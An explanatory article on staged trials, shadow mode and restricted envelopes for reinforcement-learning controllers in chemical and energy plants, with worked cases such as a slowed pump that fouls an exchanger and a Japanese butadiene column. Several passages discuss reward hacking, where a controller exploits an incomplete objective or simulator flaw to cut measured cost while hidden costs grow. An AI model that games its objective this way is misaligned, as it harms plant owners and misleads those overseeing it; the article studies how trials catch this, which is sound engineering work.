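# Staged plant trials, shadow mode and restricted operating envelopes for unproven AI control strategies

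## What a plant trial has to settle

In chemical works, large cooling systems and wind farms, control programs adjust equipment such as valves, pumps and fans in response to measured temperatures, pressures and flows. Engineers wrote most of these programs as explicit rules. In recent years some plants have also tried learned controllers, which are programs trained on data or in a simulator. A learned controller sometimes learns a strategy that contradicts engineering practice, and the plant's owners then have to decide whether to let it run. A staged plant trial helps them decide by testing the controller on the real equipment and increasing its influence in steps, so that the effects of a mistake stay small. The new controller has to beat the incumbent controller, which is whatever ran the plant before, whether fixed rules, conventional automatic control or human operators.

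### The layers of plant control

The lowest layer consists of the sensors that measure the process and the actuators that change it. Most actuators are valves, but *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), a primer from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, also lists the variable-frequency drives that set a pump's speed.

In a simple feedback loop, a controller compares a sensor's measurement with a target value, the setpoint, and moves an actuator to shrink the difference. If a tank should stay at 60 °C and the thermometer reads 58, the controller opens the steam valve a little. Engineers call this regulatory control. AIChE estimates that about five billion such loops worldwide use PID, the most common control formula.

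A feedback loop does not choose its own setpoint. That is the job of supervisory control, one layer up, which looks at many variables together and picks the targets for the loops below. Skogestad (2004), in *Control structure design for complete chemical plants*, separates the layers by time scale: regulatory control works in seconds, supervisory control in minutes, local optimisation in hours, and site-wide optimisation and scheduling in days and weeks. Each upper layer computes setpoints and the layer beneath carries them out. (Many learned controllers do the work of both the minutes layer and the hours layer, so "supervisory" covers both from here on.)

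Operators watch all of this from a control room. They answer alarms, change setpoints by hand and take over when the automation goes wrong. They are a fallible layer too, and HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from the British safety regulator, gives a typical failure rate of one in ten for an operator who must take the correct action on demand.

The safety system's trips bring the plant to a safe state when it goes past a safe limit, and its interlocks block control actions that could start a hazard. HSE wants this protection to be sufficiently independent of ordinary control that one fault cannot disable both. Control Engineering's *Separating process control and safety systems* gives the example of a tank that the control system fills using one level transmitter and one valve, while the overflow protection has its own transmitter, logic and valve. The safety system protects against overflow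 and explosion, but offers much less protection against a control strategy that ruins a heat exchanger over a year, because every temperature and pressure can stay within its safe limit while that happens.

### Where a learned controller sits

A learned controller usually takes over supervisory control and leaves the loops below it in place. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes one that ran the chilled-water plants of two commercial sites. Every five minutes it sent out twelve values, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of machines to run, which conventional loops then worked to reach. In the heating network in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), the learned controller likewise overrides the supervisory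 rules, while local control still sequences the pumps and valves. The building controller in *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026), however, computes valve positions directly, as did the one on a distillation column at ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical maker.

The training method in all these cases is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from experience which actions lead to a good score. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, write the problem as a search for the policy π that gives the smallest expected sum of costs:

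minimise over π: E [ φ(x₀, u₀, x₁) + φ(x₁, u₁, x₂) + … + φ(x_T−1, u_T−1, x_T) ]

Here x is the state of the plant at each time step, u is the control action, φ is the cost of that step, and a policy is a rule that turns states into actions. Actions and states are also subject to limits. Everything the owners care about has to be included in φ or the limits, because nothing else affects training.

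Luo and colleagues defined the step cost as the energy the chiller plant used in five minutes. Their controller learned to predict energy use over the next 15 minutes, discarded candidate actions that would break a limit, and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use. A cost that arises next year can affect such a choice only if an engineer has already expressed it as a limit or a penalty.

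### Two explanations for the same saving

Suppose a learned controller does cut its stated cost, and does so with a strategy that the plant's engineers would have ruled out. One explanation is that the experts missed something. Their rule may have been a simplification, or a habit from older equipment. The other is that the objective omits something, and the engineers' rule was protecting the plant against a cost that nobody wrote down. An objective flaw is a difference between the quantity the controller optimises and what the plant's owners want, and it is usually an omitted cost:

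true cost = measured cost + omitted cost

"Measured cost" here means the cost that the objective counts, including any penalty for breaking its limits. "Omitted cost" is whatever else the owners end up paying. The plant may well have an instrument that records some sign of the omitted cost, but the objective doesn't use it.

Only the differences in cost matter when choosing between two controllers. Let ΔM be the change in measured cost when the learned controller replaces the incumbent, and ΔO the change in omitted cost. The learned controller is better if ΔM + ΔO is negative. A measured saving means that ΔM is negative, so the dispute is about ΔO.

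Machine-learning researchers have a near equivalent. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking by the gap between the reward a program optimises and the true reward. If rewards are written as negative costs, that gap is exactly the omitted cost. But a large gap is harmless if it is the same under both controllers, as with building rent, so ΔO is more useful for a plant trial. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out the conditions under which optimising an incomplete objective indefinitely drives overall value arbitrarily low. Real pumps and valves have physical limits, so a plant controller can't optimise indefinitely, but the result is still a reason to worry more about an omission as the optimiser gets stronger.

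Objectives and limits are easy to omit. Skogestad remarks that defining operating objectives is "frequently overlooked" even in conventional design. Luo and colleagues ended up with 59 limits on actions and 24 on measurements at their two sites, after long discussions with facility managers who had never had to state limits in this form. The managers could tell at once whether a given situation was acceptable, but found it much harder to list every unacceptable situation beforehand.

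Once someone has identified an omitted cost, it can be added to the objective. *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (2026) adds a penalty of €0.0133 for each compressor start to its heat-pump controller's objective, so wear and electricity are in the same currency. The penalty counts only starts, so a controller can still bring it to zero by running the compressor continuously or by never running it. The comfort term in the same objective has to rule out never running it.

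### A slower pump

In a hypothetical plant, a pump pushes river water through a heat exchanger to cool a chemical product. The operators have always run the pump at full speed, where it draws 50 kW. A learned controller, trained to minimise electricity use while holding the product temperature, slows it to 80 percent of full speed. If friction in the pipes accounts for all the resistance, pump power is proportional to the cube of speed, so the pump now draws about 26 kW. At €0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the plant saves roughly €21,400 a year.

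The operators object that slow water lets silt and slime settle in the exchanger (fouling). At full speed the exchanger needs cleaning once a year, and each cleaning costs €15,000, including lost production. Whether running the pump slowly saves money depends on how much sooner the exchanger needs cleaning.

| Time between cleanings at the slower speed | Extra cleaning cost per year | Net result per year |
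| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months (operators wrong) | €0 | €21,400 gain |
| 8 months | €7,500 | €13,900 gain |
| 6 months | €15,000 | €6,400 gain |
| 4 months | €30,000 | €8,600 loss |

If the slow pump runs for four weeks, the electricity meter shows a saving of about €1,640 in every row of the table. The trial therefore confirms the measured gain but gives no information about the disagreement.

A trial can separate the two explanations only if the omitted cost meets three conditions, all of them at once.

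A trial can detect an effect only if the effect, or an early sign of it, appears within the trial horizon, the length of time over which the trial can observe consequences. A four-week trial is too short to include a cleaning, but it might show early signs that one will be needed. If deposits build at a steady rate and cleaning falls due once heat transfer has dropped by 20 percent, the drop after four weeks is about 1.5 percent in the first row and 4.6 percent in the last. In real trials, Luo and colleagues tested their controller for three months at each site, but they note that fouling degrades chillers over months to years, so the energy saving they found is good evidence about energy use but weak evidence about wear.

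To detect deposits in a heat exchanger, a trial also has to measure something they affect. The electricity meter cannot register them. Thermometers on both sides of the exchanger and a flow meter can, if engineers use the readings to calculate heat transfer and compare only results from the same pump speed, since slower water carries heat away less well even through a clean exchanger. Product temperature is a poor indicator because a feedback loop holds it at its setpoint, compensating for the deposits by opening a valve further until the valve is fully open.

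A trial can also miss a problem that does not appear under the conditions tried. In January, when the river water is cold and clear, slime may not form at any pump speed. At half production, the plant may never need the cooling that the deposits take away. The measured gain can also vary with conditions. Luo and colleagues report larger savings in cool weather and at low load than in hot weather and at high load.

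If any of the three fails, the slow pump looks the same whether the operators are right or wrong. A longer trial fixes only a failure of the first.

### Why surprise decides nothing

The experts' reaction is not reliable evidence for or against a strategy. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that found unexpected solutions, and argues that the same optimisation process produces both the breakthroughs and the exploits. The best-known breakthrough it describes is Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move broke a convention that players learn as children, and some players thought the operator had misplaced the stone, but it helped AlphaGo win the game.

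Move 37 is a poor precedent for a plant, though. The rules of Go define winning completely, so AlphaGo's objective omitted no costs and a surprising move could only be good or bad play. On a plant, a control strategy may also surprise experts because its objective omits a cost. Experts are as surprised by that as by a real discovery, so their surprise doesn't help distinguish the two.

The reason for experts' surprise is more informative than the surprise itself. The controller of Luo and colleagues often set the condenser water (which carries heat from the chillers to the cooling towers) colder than the incumbent rules did. The towers then used more power and the chillers less, and total power fell. The old rules had kept that temperature fixed because the best trade-off depends on weather, load and the number of machines running, which is too much for a simple rule. The experts' practice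 was therefore a simplification, and anyone could check the mechanism on the power meters. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports similar surprise among operators at Google's data centres when a related system made colder water than normal in winter. Ali and colleagues guard against the opposite case, where energy use falls because the controller does its job badly. They give their valve controller no reward for using less energy than a target, because such a reward would favour a closed valve "while comfort collapses". A trial can test an objection that predicts a specific fault, such as "this will foul the exchanger by spring", but not one that only appeals to habit, such as "we never run it like that".

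A strange strategy may also perform poorly on its own objective. In a 90-day simulation, the controller that Lademann and colleagues studied ran the heating network at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.8 under rule-based control. In three days on the real network, it cost 8.6 compared with 8.3, and heat supply fell further below its target temperature. Three days with different starting conditions are weak evidence on cost, but a short trial can at least reveal this kind of failure.

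### Why a simulator cannot find what it leaves out

A computer can simulate ten years of slow pumping overnight, but this solves the time problem only if the simulator includes the omitted cost. If the simulated exchanger has a fixed capacity to transfer heat, it never fouls. ΔO is then zero for every strategy by construction, and simulating more years only makes the estimate of ΔM more precise.

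Good agreement with plant data does not remove the difficulty. The simulator behind the heating-network controller matched measured electricity use to within 6 percent and gas use to within 5 percent, but the check covered only two days, far too short to test a model of wear. A simulator built from plant records can also be wrong about the effects of actions. Ali and colleagues found that, for some rooms, theirs had learned the old controller's pattern of opening the valve when the room was hot, instead of the valve's effect on the room, and they abandoned the simulator. A simulator can still show how much the answer depends on a guess. Engineers who suspect fouling can simulate a slow rate and a fast one and see whether the saving remains in both cases.

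### Open loop, closed loop and the trial methods

In closed loop, the controller's actions change the plant, and those changes affect its next decision. In open loop, its outputs do not affect the measurements it later receives. (Process engineers also use "open loop" for a sequence of actions fixed in advance, as Bloor and colleagues do.) If the learned controller computes a pump speed of 80 percent in open loop while the real pump stays at full speed, the river water keeps scouring the exchanger as before. Any harm the new strategy would cause by changing the plant can therefore appear only once a person or a machine carries it out.

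The trial methods differ in how much control they give the new controller. In shadow mode, it reads live data and computes actions without applying them. In advisory mode, it recommends actions and operators decide which to apply. A step test changes one plant setting and holds it there to measure the response. In an alternating trial, which statisticians call a switchback experiment, the new and incumbent controllers take turns running the same plant. A restricted operating envelope lets the learned controller act by itself within limits on settings, rates of change, equipment and conditions, and a simpler, trusted fallback controller takes over outside those limits.

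## The stages of a trial, from simulator to direct control

Plants rarely rely on one of these methods alone. They usually put a learned controller through several in turn, starting with those that can do the least harm. Between one stage and the next comes a gate, a decision point where engineers either give the controller more influence or send it back for changes. A typical sequence looks like this:

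| Stage | What enters | Evidence collected | What opens the gate | What sends the controller back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator | Design data, plant records, a stated objective | Simulated cost; behaviour during disturbances | The simulator matches plant records, and the controller beats the incumbent in it | A poor match, or broken limits |
| Engineering review | The best controller from training | Its choices on recorded and live data, which nobody carries out | Engineers judge the choices safe and useful | Unsafe or unexplained choices; no clear benefit |
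| Operator-entered settings | The reviewed controller, connected to live data | The plant's response to the settings that operators accept | Steady operation and good product | Swings, poor product, frequent refusals |
| Direct control | The controller, its limits and a fallback controller | Cost, quality and interventions over days or weeks | A run without serious trouble | Takeovers, broken limits, or a saving that fails to appear |
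| Routine use | The adopted version | Long-run cost and maintenance records | (no further gate) | Changed equipment or worsening results |

Step tests and alternating trials come in where this sequence leaves a question open, such as how the plant responds to one disputed setting.

Most learned controllers never get past the simulator stage. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a review by Wang and Hong, who found that only 11 percent of studies on reinforcement learning for buildings had applied it in a real building. Bloor and colleagues describe a similar gap in the process industries and suggest that it may be caused by how much training data the algorithms need.

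Engineers who pass a harmful controller at a gate may still discover the mistake at a later stage, but if they reject a good one, they will not find out, because it never runs.

### A butadiene column in Japan

The best-known trial to go through the whole sequence took place at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, which belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022. A distillation column there purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Waste heat warms the bottom of the column, and steam supplies the rest of the heat. The waste heat and the weather vary, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as little steam as possible. The company had tried and failed to automate the job with conventional methods, so the operators were the incumbent controller.

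Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, supplied the learned controller. The most detailed account of the trial is in the minutes of a plant safety meeting at METI, Japan's industry ministry, *スマート保安官民協議会高圧ガス保安部会（第３回）議事録* (2022). Engineers built a simulator from design data and checked it against operating records. Training that would have taken a month on the plant took a day on the simulator, so they repeated the training several times and kept the version that compared best with past data.

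For the review, they installed the system at the plant and gave it live data and two years of records, while plant staff examined its proposals. Yokogawa (2022) lists what they checked: whether control was stable, what the controller did when problems occurred, and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions.

Operators then set the valves by hand, following the controller's output. This stage lasted three months according to the minutes, but six according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which reports a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. Product quality varied too much and the liquid level swung too far, faults that neither the simulator nor the review had caught. The engineers revised the controller and chose the version with the least variation. It still tended to run higher than the operators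 did, but the engineers judged the difference harmless to quality.

The controller moved the valves itself for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Rule-based limits constrained it, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off. Sakura reports no manual takeover and no off-specification product. At their previous pace, operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time.

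In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators telephoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they should stop the AI, because it was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. They evidently left it on, since it ran without a break. The absence of takeovers therefore depended on people's decisions as well as on how well the controller behaved, and a more cautious person answering the phone might have had the AI stopped for the same valve movements.

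Even taken at face value, 35 days without a serious fault rule out a controller that fails every few days, but not one that fails once a month. If serious faults occur at random at a constant rate of λ per day, the chance of seeing none in 35 days is e^(−35λ). That chance falls to 5 percent when λ is about 0.086, or one fault every 12 days.

The years since then provide better evidence of reliability. METI's *スマート保安官民協議会高圧ガス保安部会（第 4 回）議事録* (2023) records uptime above 95 percent over the following year, when outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, according to Sakura. By 2026 the system had been in routine use for over four years, and he says the model had not caused any problems.

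However, more than one version of the model produced that record. Yokogawa (2023) cites as evidence of robustness that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. But the company's case study lists a new version starting in April 2022, after the shutdown, and the ministry's 2023 minutes mention a stop to replace the model. The old version may have run for a while after the restart. A retrained controller can behave differently from its predecessor, so the evidence from earlier gates only partly applies to it, and the companies have not described which checks they repeated.

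### The 40 percent saving

Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials claim that the controller cut steam use by 40 percent compared with manual control. All the figures come from the vendor and its customer, and Control Global's article also had Yokogawa's support. Neither has published a concurrent comparison of the operators and the controller running the column under the same conditions.

A footnote to Yokogawa's 2023 announcement defines the baseline as the steam "previously used to maintain the liquid level". That may be less than all the steam the column uses. If that steam were half the total, a 40 percent cut would save 20 percent of the total. The announcement also compares periods before and after a maintenance shutdown, and a cleaned heat exchanger can recover more waste heat whether AI or operators control the valves.

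There is still good reason to expect some saving, because the controller was supposed to replace steam with waste heat, and steam is easy to meter. The published evidence is much stronger for the claim that a learned controller can run this column for years than for the 40 percent figure.

### Should engineers have to understand the strategy?

At the review stage, the ENEOS team returned the model to training if its behaviour was difficult to explain. This precaution makes it harder to learn whether the model has found something new, because a strategy that contradicts engineering practice is likely to be hard to explain at first. If reviewers keep retraining the model until nothing puzzles them, the strategies that most need a trial may never get one, and the plant will end up testing a faster version of its engineers' existing methods.

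Requiring reviewers to explain a strategy before passing it helps only if they can explain real improvements more often than flawed strategies. Suppose training produces 100 unfamiliar strategies, of which 30 are real improvements and 70 exploit an error in the simulator or the objective. If reviewers can explain 60 percent of the improvements and 20 percent of the others, they pass 18 good strategies and 14 bad ones. The share of good strategies rises from 30 to 56 percent, but the reviewers reject 12 improvements. If they can explain both kinds equally often, the share stays at 30 percent and the review only reduces the number of strategies.

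A review that relies on explanations can also pass the wrong strategies. The slow pump in the earlier example is easy to explain, because a slower pump uses less electricity. This accounts for the measured saving but leaves out the fouling. To guard against a flaw in the objective, reviewers have to ask what else the strategy changes, as well as why it saves money.

The case for the gate is nonetheless strong, mainly because trials are short. Measurements from a five-week run cannot show what happens to a heat exchanger in its second year, but an engineer with an explanation of how the strategy works can reason about which equipment it loads and what might wear out. When an omitted cost would appear only after the trial ends, this reasoning may be the only evidence available before the damage occurs.

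A controller trained in a simulator can also learn to exploit physics that the real plant does not have, and an action that no engineer can explain may be a symptom of that. Sending the model back takes about a day of computing, which is much better than finding the error on a live column.

Operators also have to supervise the controller, and those who cannot tell an odd but sound valve movement from a malfunction will stop it too often or too late. The telephone calls at Yokkaichi suggest that this difficulty remained even after a long period of entering the settings by hand. Lademann and colleagues write that explaining individual actions may not be enough to win operators' acceptance if the whole pattern of operation looks foreign to them.

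The ENEOS gate did not remove every unfamiliar behaviour. Plant staff still describe valve operations "that humans would never think of", and they attribute some of the difference to the controller's ability to work both valves at once, which a person cannot do. Nobody had operated the column that way, but the advantage is easy to understand once someone points it out. A sensible reviewer would therefore reject only behaviour that remains unexplained after a serious attempt to explain it. The companies have not described the behaviours they rejected, so outsiders cannot tell whether the team applied this standard.

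Engineers can make their explanations of a learned strategy more systematic. *Explaining deep reinforcement learning based control strategy optimization* studies a learned strategy for a cooling system in a metalworking plant. It combines an analysis of the strategy's behaviour with SHAP, a method that calculates how much each input contributed to a decision. SHAP can show that the controller reacted to the outdoor temperature, but engineers need physics to judge whether that reaction was right.

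*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) avoids the problem by keeping the learned strategy within the operating recipes and linear controllers that chemical engineers already use. This format makes the strategy readable, but it also excludes, before training starts, any strategy that does not fit the form of a recipe. That exclusion is less visible than a rejection at a review.

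A written assessment can serve part of the same purpose without requiring anyone to find each action natural. FDMA's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, from Japan's fire and disaster agency, connects the assessment of AI with established hazard studies and includes examples of completed records. The oil company ENEOS used the Japanese guidelines in a separate project in which an AI ran a butadiene extraction unit for two days. According to METI's 2022 minutes, the unit already had a hazard study and interlocks, but the company had no precedent for judging an AI in control of it. The assessment found two gaps. The system covered only steady operation, so it had to signal clearly when the plant was starting up or shutting down. It also needed a way to warn operators when it had too little training data for the current situation.

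### The ETA Research Factory

The heating network at TU Darmstadt's ETA Research Factory, which came up earlier for its disappointing three days, shows what a gate can catch when researchers publish both sides of the comparison. Two combined heat and power units burn gas to make heat and electricity, a boiler makes heat alone, and a storage tank shifts heat from one hour to another. Lademann and colleagues report these results:

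| Measure | Simulation, 90 days: rules | Simulation, 90 days: learned | Real network, 3 days: rules | Real network, 3 days: learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean run of the heat and power units (h) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

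The study's overall score, which combines costs and penalties, shows the same reversal as the cost row. The learned controller lost about 15 points a day in simulation and 99 on the real network. The rules lost about 20 and 32, so a harder test period explains little of the increase in the learned controller's losses.

A warning sign appeared while the learned controller was still in the simulator. It cut the mean run of the heat and power units from 15.6 hours to 4.4, and each additional start causes wear. The manufacturer requires a mean of at least three hours, and the researchers had blocked any action that would end a run sooner than that, so the controller met the requirement while starting the units far more often than the rules did. An engineer who checked only cost at this gate would have seen an improvement and missed the question of whether the savings justified the extra wear.

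The mean run lengths in the real trial were nearly equal, 10.8 hours against 11.2, but they are weak evidence about wear. The learned controller left the second heat and power unit off throughout, and a single unit has time for only about six runs of that length in 72 hours. One more start in the same running time would have lowered the mean to about 9.3 hours, a bigger change than the difference between the two controllers. The mean also doesn't reflect how the work is shared, so leaving one unit off does not worsen it, even though the other unit carries the whole load.

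Besides leaving one unit idle, the controller kept the storage tank permanently active and often switched it between charging and discharging, contrary to rule-based practice. The researchers explain that the extra water makes temperatures change more slowly, which helps stability. The strategy still wasn't an improvement, because it did not exploit changes in electricity prices, which was a large part of the reason for having storage. They attribute this failure to the lack of price and demand forecasts among the controller's inputs, the weights in the objective, and a discount factor that gave too little value to later savings.

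The researchers had also limited the available strategies beforehand. Each of the four devices had three options, such as off and two fixed setpoints for the boiler, so the controller picked one of 81 combinations every three minutes. This made operation steadier but ruled out any strategy that needs an intermediate setting. A poor result is therefore evidence against this controller with these options, but much weaker evidence against learned control of heating networks in general.

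Three days of trials can establish little about cost. If the two controllers had run on three matched pairs of days, the daily differences would need a standard deviation below about 0.12 cents for a 95 percent confidence interval around the average difference of 0.3 cents to exclude zero. That is hard to achieve when electricity prices change through the day and factory demand differs between weekdays and weekends. The actual runs were even less comparable because they started from different conditions, and a tank that is warm at the start supplies heat that isn't paid for during the test.

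The temperature shortfall is more convincing. By the same calculation, a 2.4 K difference would stand out if the daily differences had a standard deviation below about 1 K. Such a shortfall also justifies sending a controller back after a short run, because the network's main purpose is to supply heat at the required temperature.

Part of the trouble was probably how the simulator had been validated. *Framework for the development and sim2real transfer of control strategies* describes an earlier check at the factory, in which the simulator underestimated electricity use by 13.3 percent and gas use by 11.6 percent over 24 hours. The errors had halved by the later work, but several of the fitted parameters were at the edge of their permitted range, which is often a sign that they are compensating for something missing from the model. The earlier check also used the conventional control strategy,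 and agreement under that strategy is weak support for predictions about a controller that never turns the storage off.

A stricter simulator gate would test the finished controller on versions of the plant it did not train on. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* does this for a fusion device.

 

In that 2026 paper, a controller trained on a reconstruction of one plasma shot ran on four reconstructions without retuning. It recovered from the initial offset in 10 to 19 milliseconds on each. The paper then covers tests on the device itself.

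The Darmstadt group has also released its data. *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System* contains the simulated and real runs of the learned controller and two other advanced controllers, along with 16 months of minute-by-minute operating conditions. Readers can use it to redo the comparison, which is not possible for the 40 percent figure from Yokkaichi.

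### Other trials reported in 2026

Most other industrial trials reported in 2026 resemble Yokkaichi more than Darmstadt in what they disclose. The petrochemical company Borouge and the automation supplier Honeywell completed a proof of concept at a live plant in Ruwais, in the United Arab Emirates. WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) gives a potential efficiency gain of "up to 20 percent" and a reduction in operating costs of up to 15 percent, but no baseline or method of comparison. Such figures are of little use to an engineer deciding whether a trial should move to its next stage.

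The German chemical business Evonik Oxeno has models at the operator stage in Marl and Antwerp, where staff review each recommendation before changing anything. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that daily steam use in one distillation process fell by an average of 6 percent after operators received a dashboard based on the models in late 2024. This is also a before-and-after figure, and a change in feedstock or weather could more easily explain a 6 percent drop than a 40 percent one. The company is now developing automatic transfer of the results to the control system, which would remove the operators' chance to refuse a setting before it is applied.

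Evonik's pilot in Singapore with Imubit, an American supplier of industrial AI, started more cautiously. Evonik and Imubit (2026) describe an open-loop trial that gives operators and engineers information about catalyst life and about trade-offs between throughput, yield and energy. During the trial, the partners are establishing performance baselines and ways of measuring the results, and they will decide on any further deployment only after a review. If they keep to that order, they will have a baseline from before the software controls anything. The information on catalyst life also covers a cost that builds up slowly, which a short trial of energy use would miss.

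## Shadow mode: the controller computes but does not act

In shadow mode, the system logs the controller's actions but never sends them to the equipment. This is often the controller's first contact with the live plant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, puts shadow mode fourth in a six-step path to deployment, after tests on held-out scenarios, simulator stress tests and replay on a digital twin (a simulator matched to a particular system), and before a small live trial.

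### One shadow cycle

In the hypothetical river-water plant described earlier, a five-minute cycle might go like this:

1. At 10:00 the learned controller reads the sensors. The pump is at full speed, the product is at its setpoint and the river is at 14 °C.
2. It computes an action, which is to slow the pump to 80 percent.
3. The software logs this beside the incumbent's choice, 100 percent.
4. The controller's model predicts the power draw for both choices, about 26 kW at 80 percent and 50 kW at full speed.
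5. The software discards the action. The pump stays at full speed, and the next cycle starts from whatever state the incumbent has produced.

At 10:05 engineers can compare the 50 kW prediction with the electricity meter, but they cannot check the 26 kW prediction because the pump never slowed down. An accurate 50 kW prediction only indirectly supports the 26 kW one, since a model whose predictions do not depend on its action inputs may still predict operation under the existing controller very well.

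### What the log tests well

Live data contain faults that engineers usually clean out of training records, such as a temperature reading stuck at its last value or a pressure in the wrong unit. A shadow run shows how the controller responds to these faults. Engineers can also feed the shadow copy false readings on purpose, which would be reckless with a controller that was moving the valves.

Timestamps show delays, such as a flow reading that takes 90 seconds to arrive or a calculation that takes six minutes in a five-minute cycle. Both are easy to fix at this stage.

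The log also shows how often the controller proposes a forbidden action. A shadow run can check limits on actions directly, because they apply to the proposal itself. Limits on measurements such as temperature are harder to check, because the run doesn't show how the plant would have responded to the proposal.

Engineers can then map where the two controllers disagree. If the controllers choose nearly the same settings by day and very different ones on cold nights, the cold nights must account for most of any difference in cost and most of the risk. The map also helps operators raise objections before the plant changes anything. An operator who reads "80 percent, river at 24 °C" in the log can point out that slime grows fastest in warm water before anyone slows the pump.

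The length of the run should depend on the rarest fault engineers want to catch. If a sensor fails at random about once every 30 days, a two-week run has a 37 percent chance of including a failure (1 − e^(−14/30)), and a 90-day run has a 95 percent chance. A long run costs little because it puts no production at risk.

Engineers can run other parts of the software in shadow too. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) let a learned policy drive a real car while the two reward calculations from its training ran in shadow on live sensor data, to compare the calculated risk with how the car behaved. A plant could test a revised objective the same way, by calculating a proposed wear penalty on live data for a few weeks before training a controller on it.

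The controller sends no commands to the equipment during a shadow run, so the run does not test the code that sends them and cannot reveal a sticking valve, a wrong output address or a setpoint that the lower-level control loop fails to reach.

### States the shadow controller never reaches

The incumbent produced every state in a shadow log. If the shadow controller would pump slowly and leave the exchanger warmer and coated with silt, it never has to run the exchanger in that condition. Machine-learning researchers use the term state-distribution mismatch for the difference between the states used to train or test a policy and the states the policy itself produces.

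The mismatch matters because errors can compound. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes this in robots trained to imitate an expert. A small mistake moves the robot to a state that is rare in the expert's data, the policy performs worse there, and the next mistake is larger. Errors can't compound this way in shadow mode, because the incumbent controls the plant and the AI controller's mistakes don't affect the next measurement.

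*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) distinguishes the policy's error on states the expert visits, which a shadow log measures, from its error over the whole path when it acts by itself. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the second error can exceed the first by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even when the system is smooth and stable. For instance, an error that grows by 10 percent a step is 17 times as large after 30 steps. The proof concerns a worst case, so it doesn't imply that a typical chemical plant behaves this way, but it shows that small errors in shadow mode don't guarantee small errors in operation.

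Shadow mode can also distort the output of a controller with internal memory. Many controllers contain an integral term, which adds up past errors so the correction grows while an error persists. Suppose the incumbent controller holds a tank half a degree above the shadow controller's target, and the shadow controller's integral term adds 0.1 percent of valve opening per degree of error per minute. The correction never reaches the valve, so the error never shrinks, and after eight hours the term has grown to 24 percent of valve opening. The log then shows a large disagreement between the two controllers that would not have arisen if the shadow controller had been controlling the valve.

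Engineers usually prevent this drift by resetting the memory at each step to match the action the plant actually received, but the shadow run then no longer tests how the memory behaves over hours. They face the same choice with learned controllers that take their own previous actions as inputs.

### A tank that passes in shadow

A small example shows how a controller can look sensible at every step and still be unusable. Let x(t) be the level of liquid in a tank, in centimetres above its target, at minute t. The controller acts on a reading that is two minutes old and removes a fraction K of the deviation in it:

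x(t+1) = x(t) − K·x(t−2)

The new controller uses K = 0.7 and the incumbent uses K = 0.2, so the new controller reacts more strongly to the same readings. When the record begins, the level has been 10 cm too high for the last three readings.

| Minute | Level under the incumbent (cm) | Change proposed in shadow (cm) | Level if the new controller runs the tank (cm) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.0 | −7.0 | 10.0 |
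| 1 | 8.0 | −7.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | −7.0 | −4.0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | −5.6 | −11.0 |
| 4 | 2.4 | −4.2 | −13.1 |
| 5 | 1.2 | −2.8 | −10.3 |
| 6 | 0.4 | −1.7 | −2.6 |
| 7 | −0.1 | −0.8 | 6.6 |
| 8 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 13.8 |
| 9 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 15.6 |
| 10 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 11.0 |
| 11 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 12 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −9.6 |

The third column is all that a shadow run records about the new controller. The proposed changes start at 7 cm, always oppose the measured deviation, and shrink to almost zero as the existing controller brings the level to its target. From minute 2, the proposed change is larger than the current deviation, but it would overshoot by less than 2 cm.

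In closed loop, the same rule makes the level swing around its target. The level falls to 13.1 cm below target, rises to 15.6 cm above, and would next fall to 18.2 cm below. Each swing is nearly a fifth larger than the last, and this growth would continue until the tank overflows or a valve reaches its stop. The controller keeps pushing the level down for two minutes after it has crossed the target because the level measurement reaches it late.

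The exact limit is known. Matsunaga, in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, quotes a result by Levin and colleagues and by Kuruklis. With a delay of k steps, this kind of loop settles only if

0 < K < 2·cos( kπ / (2k + 1) )

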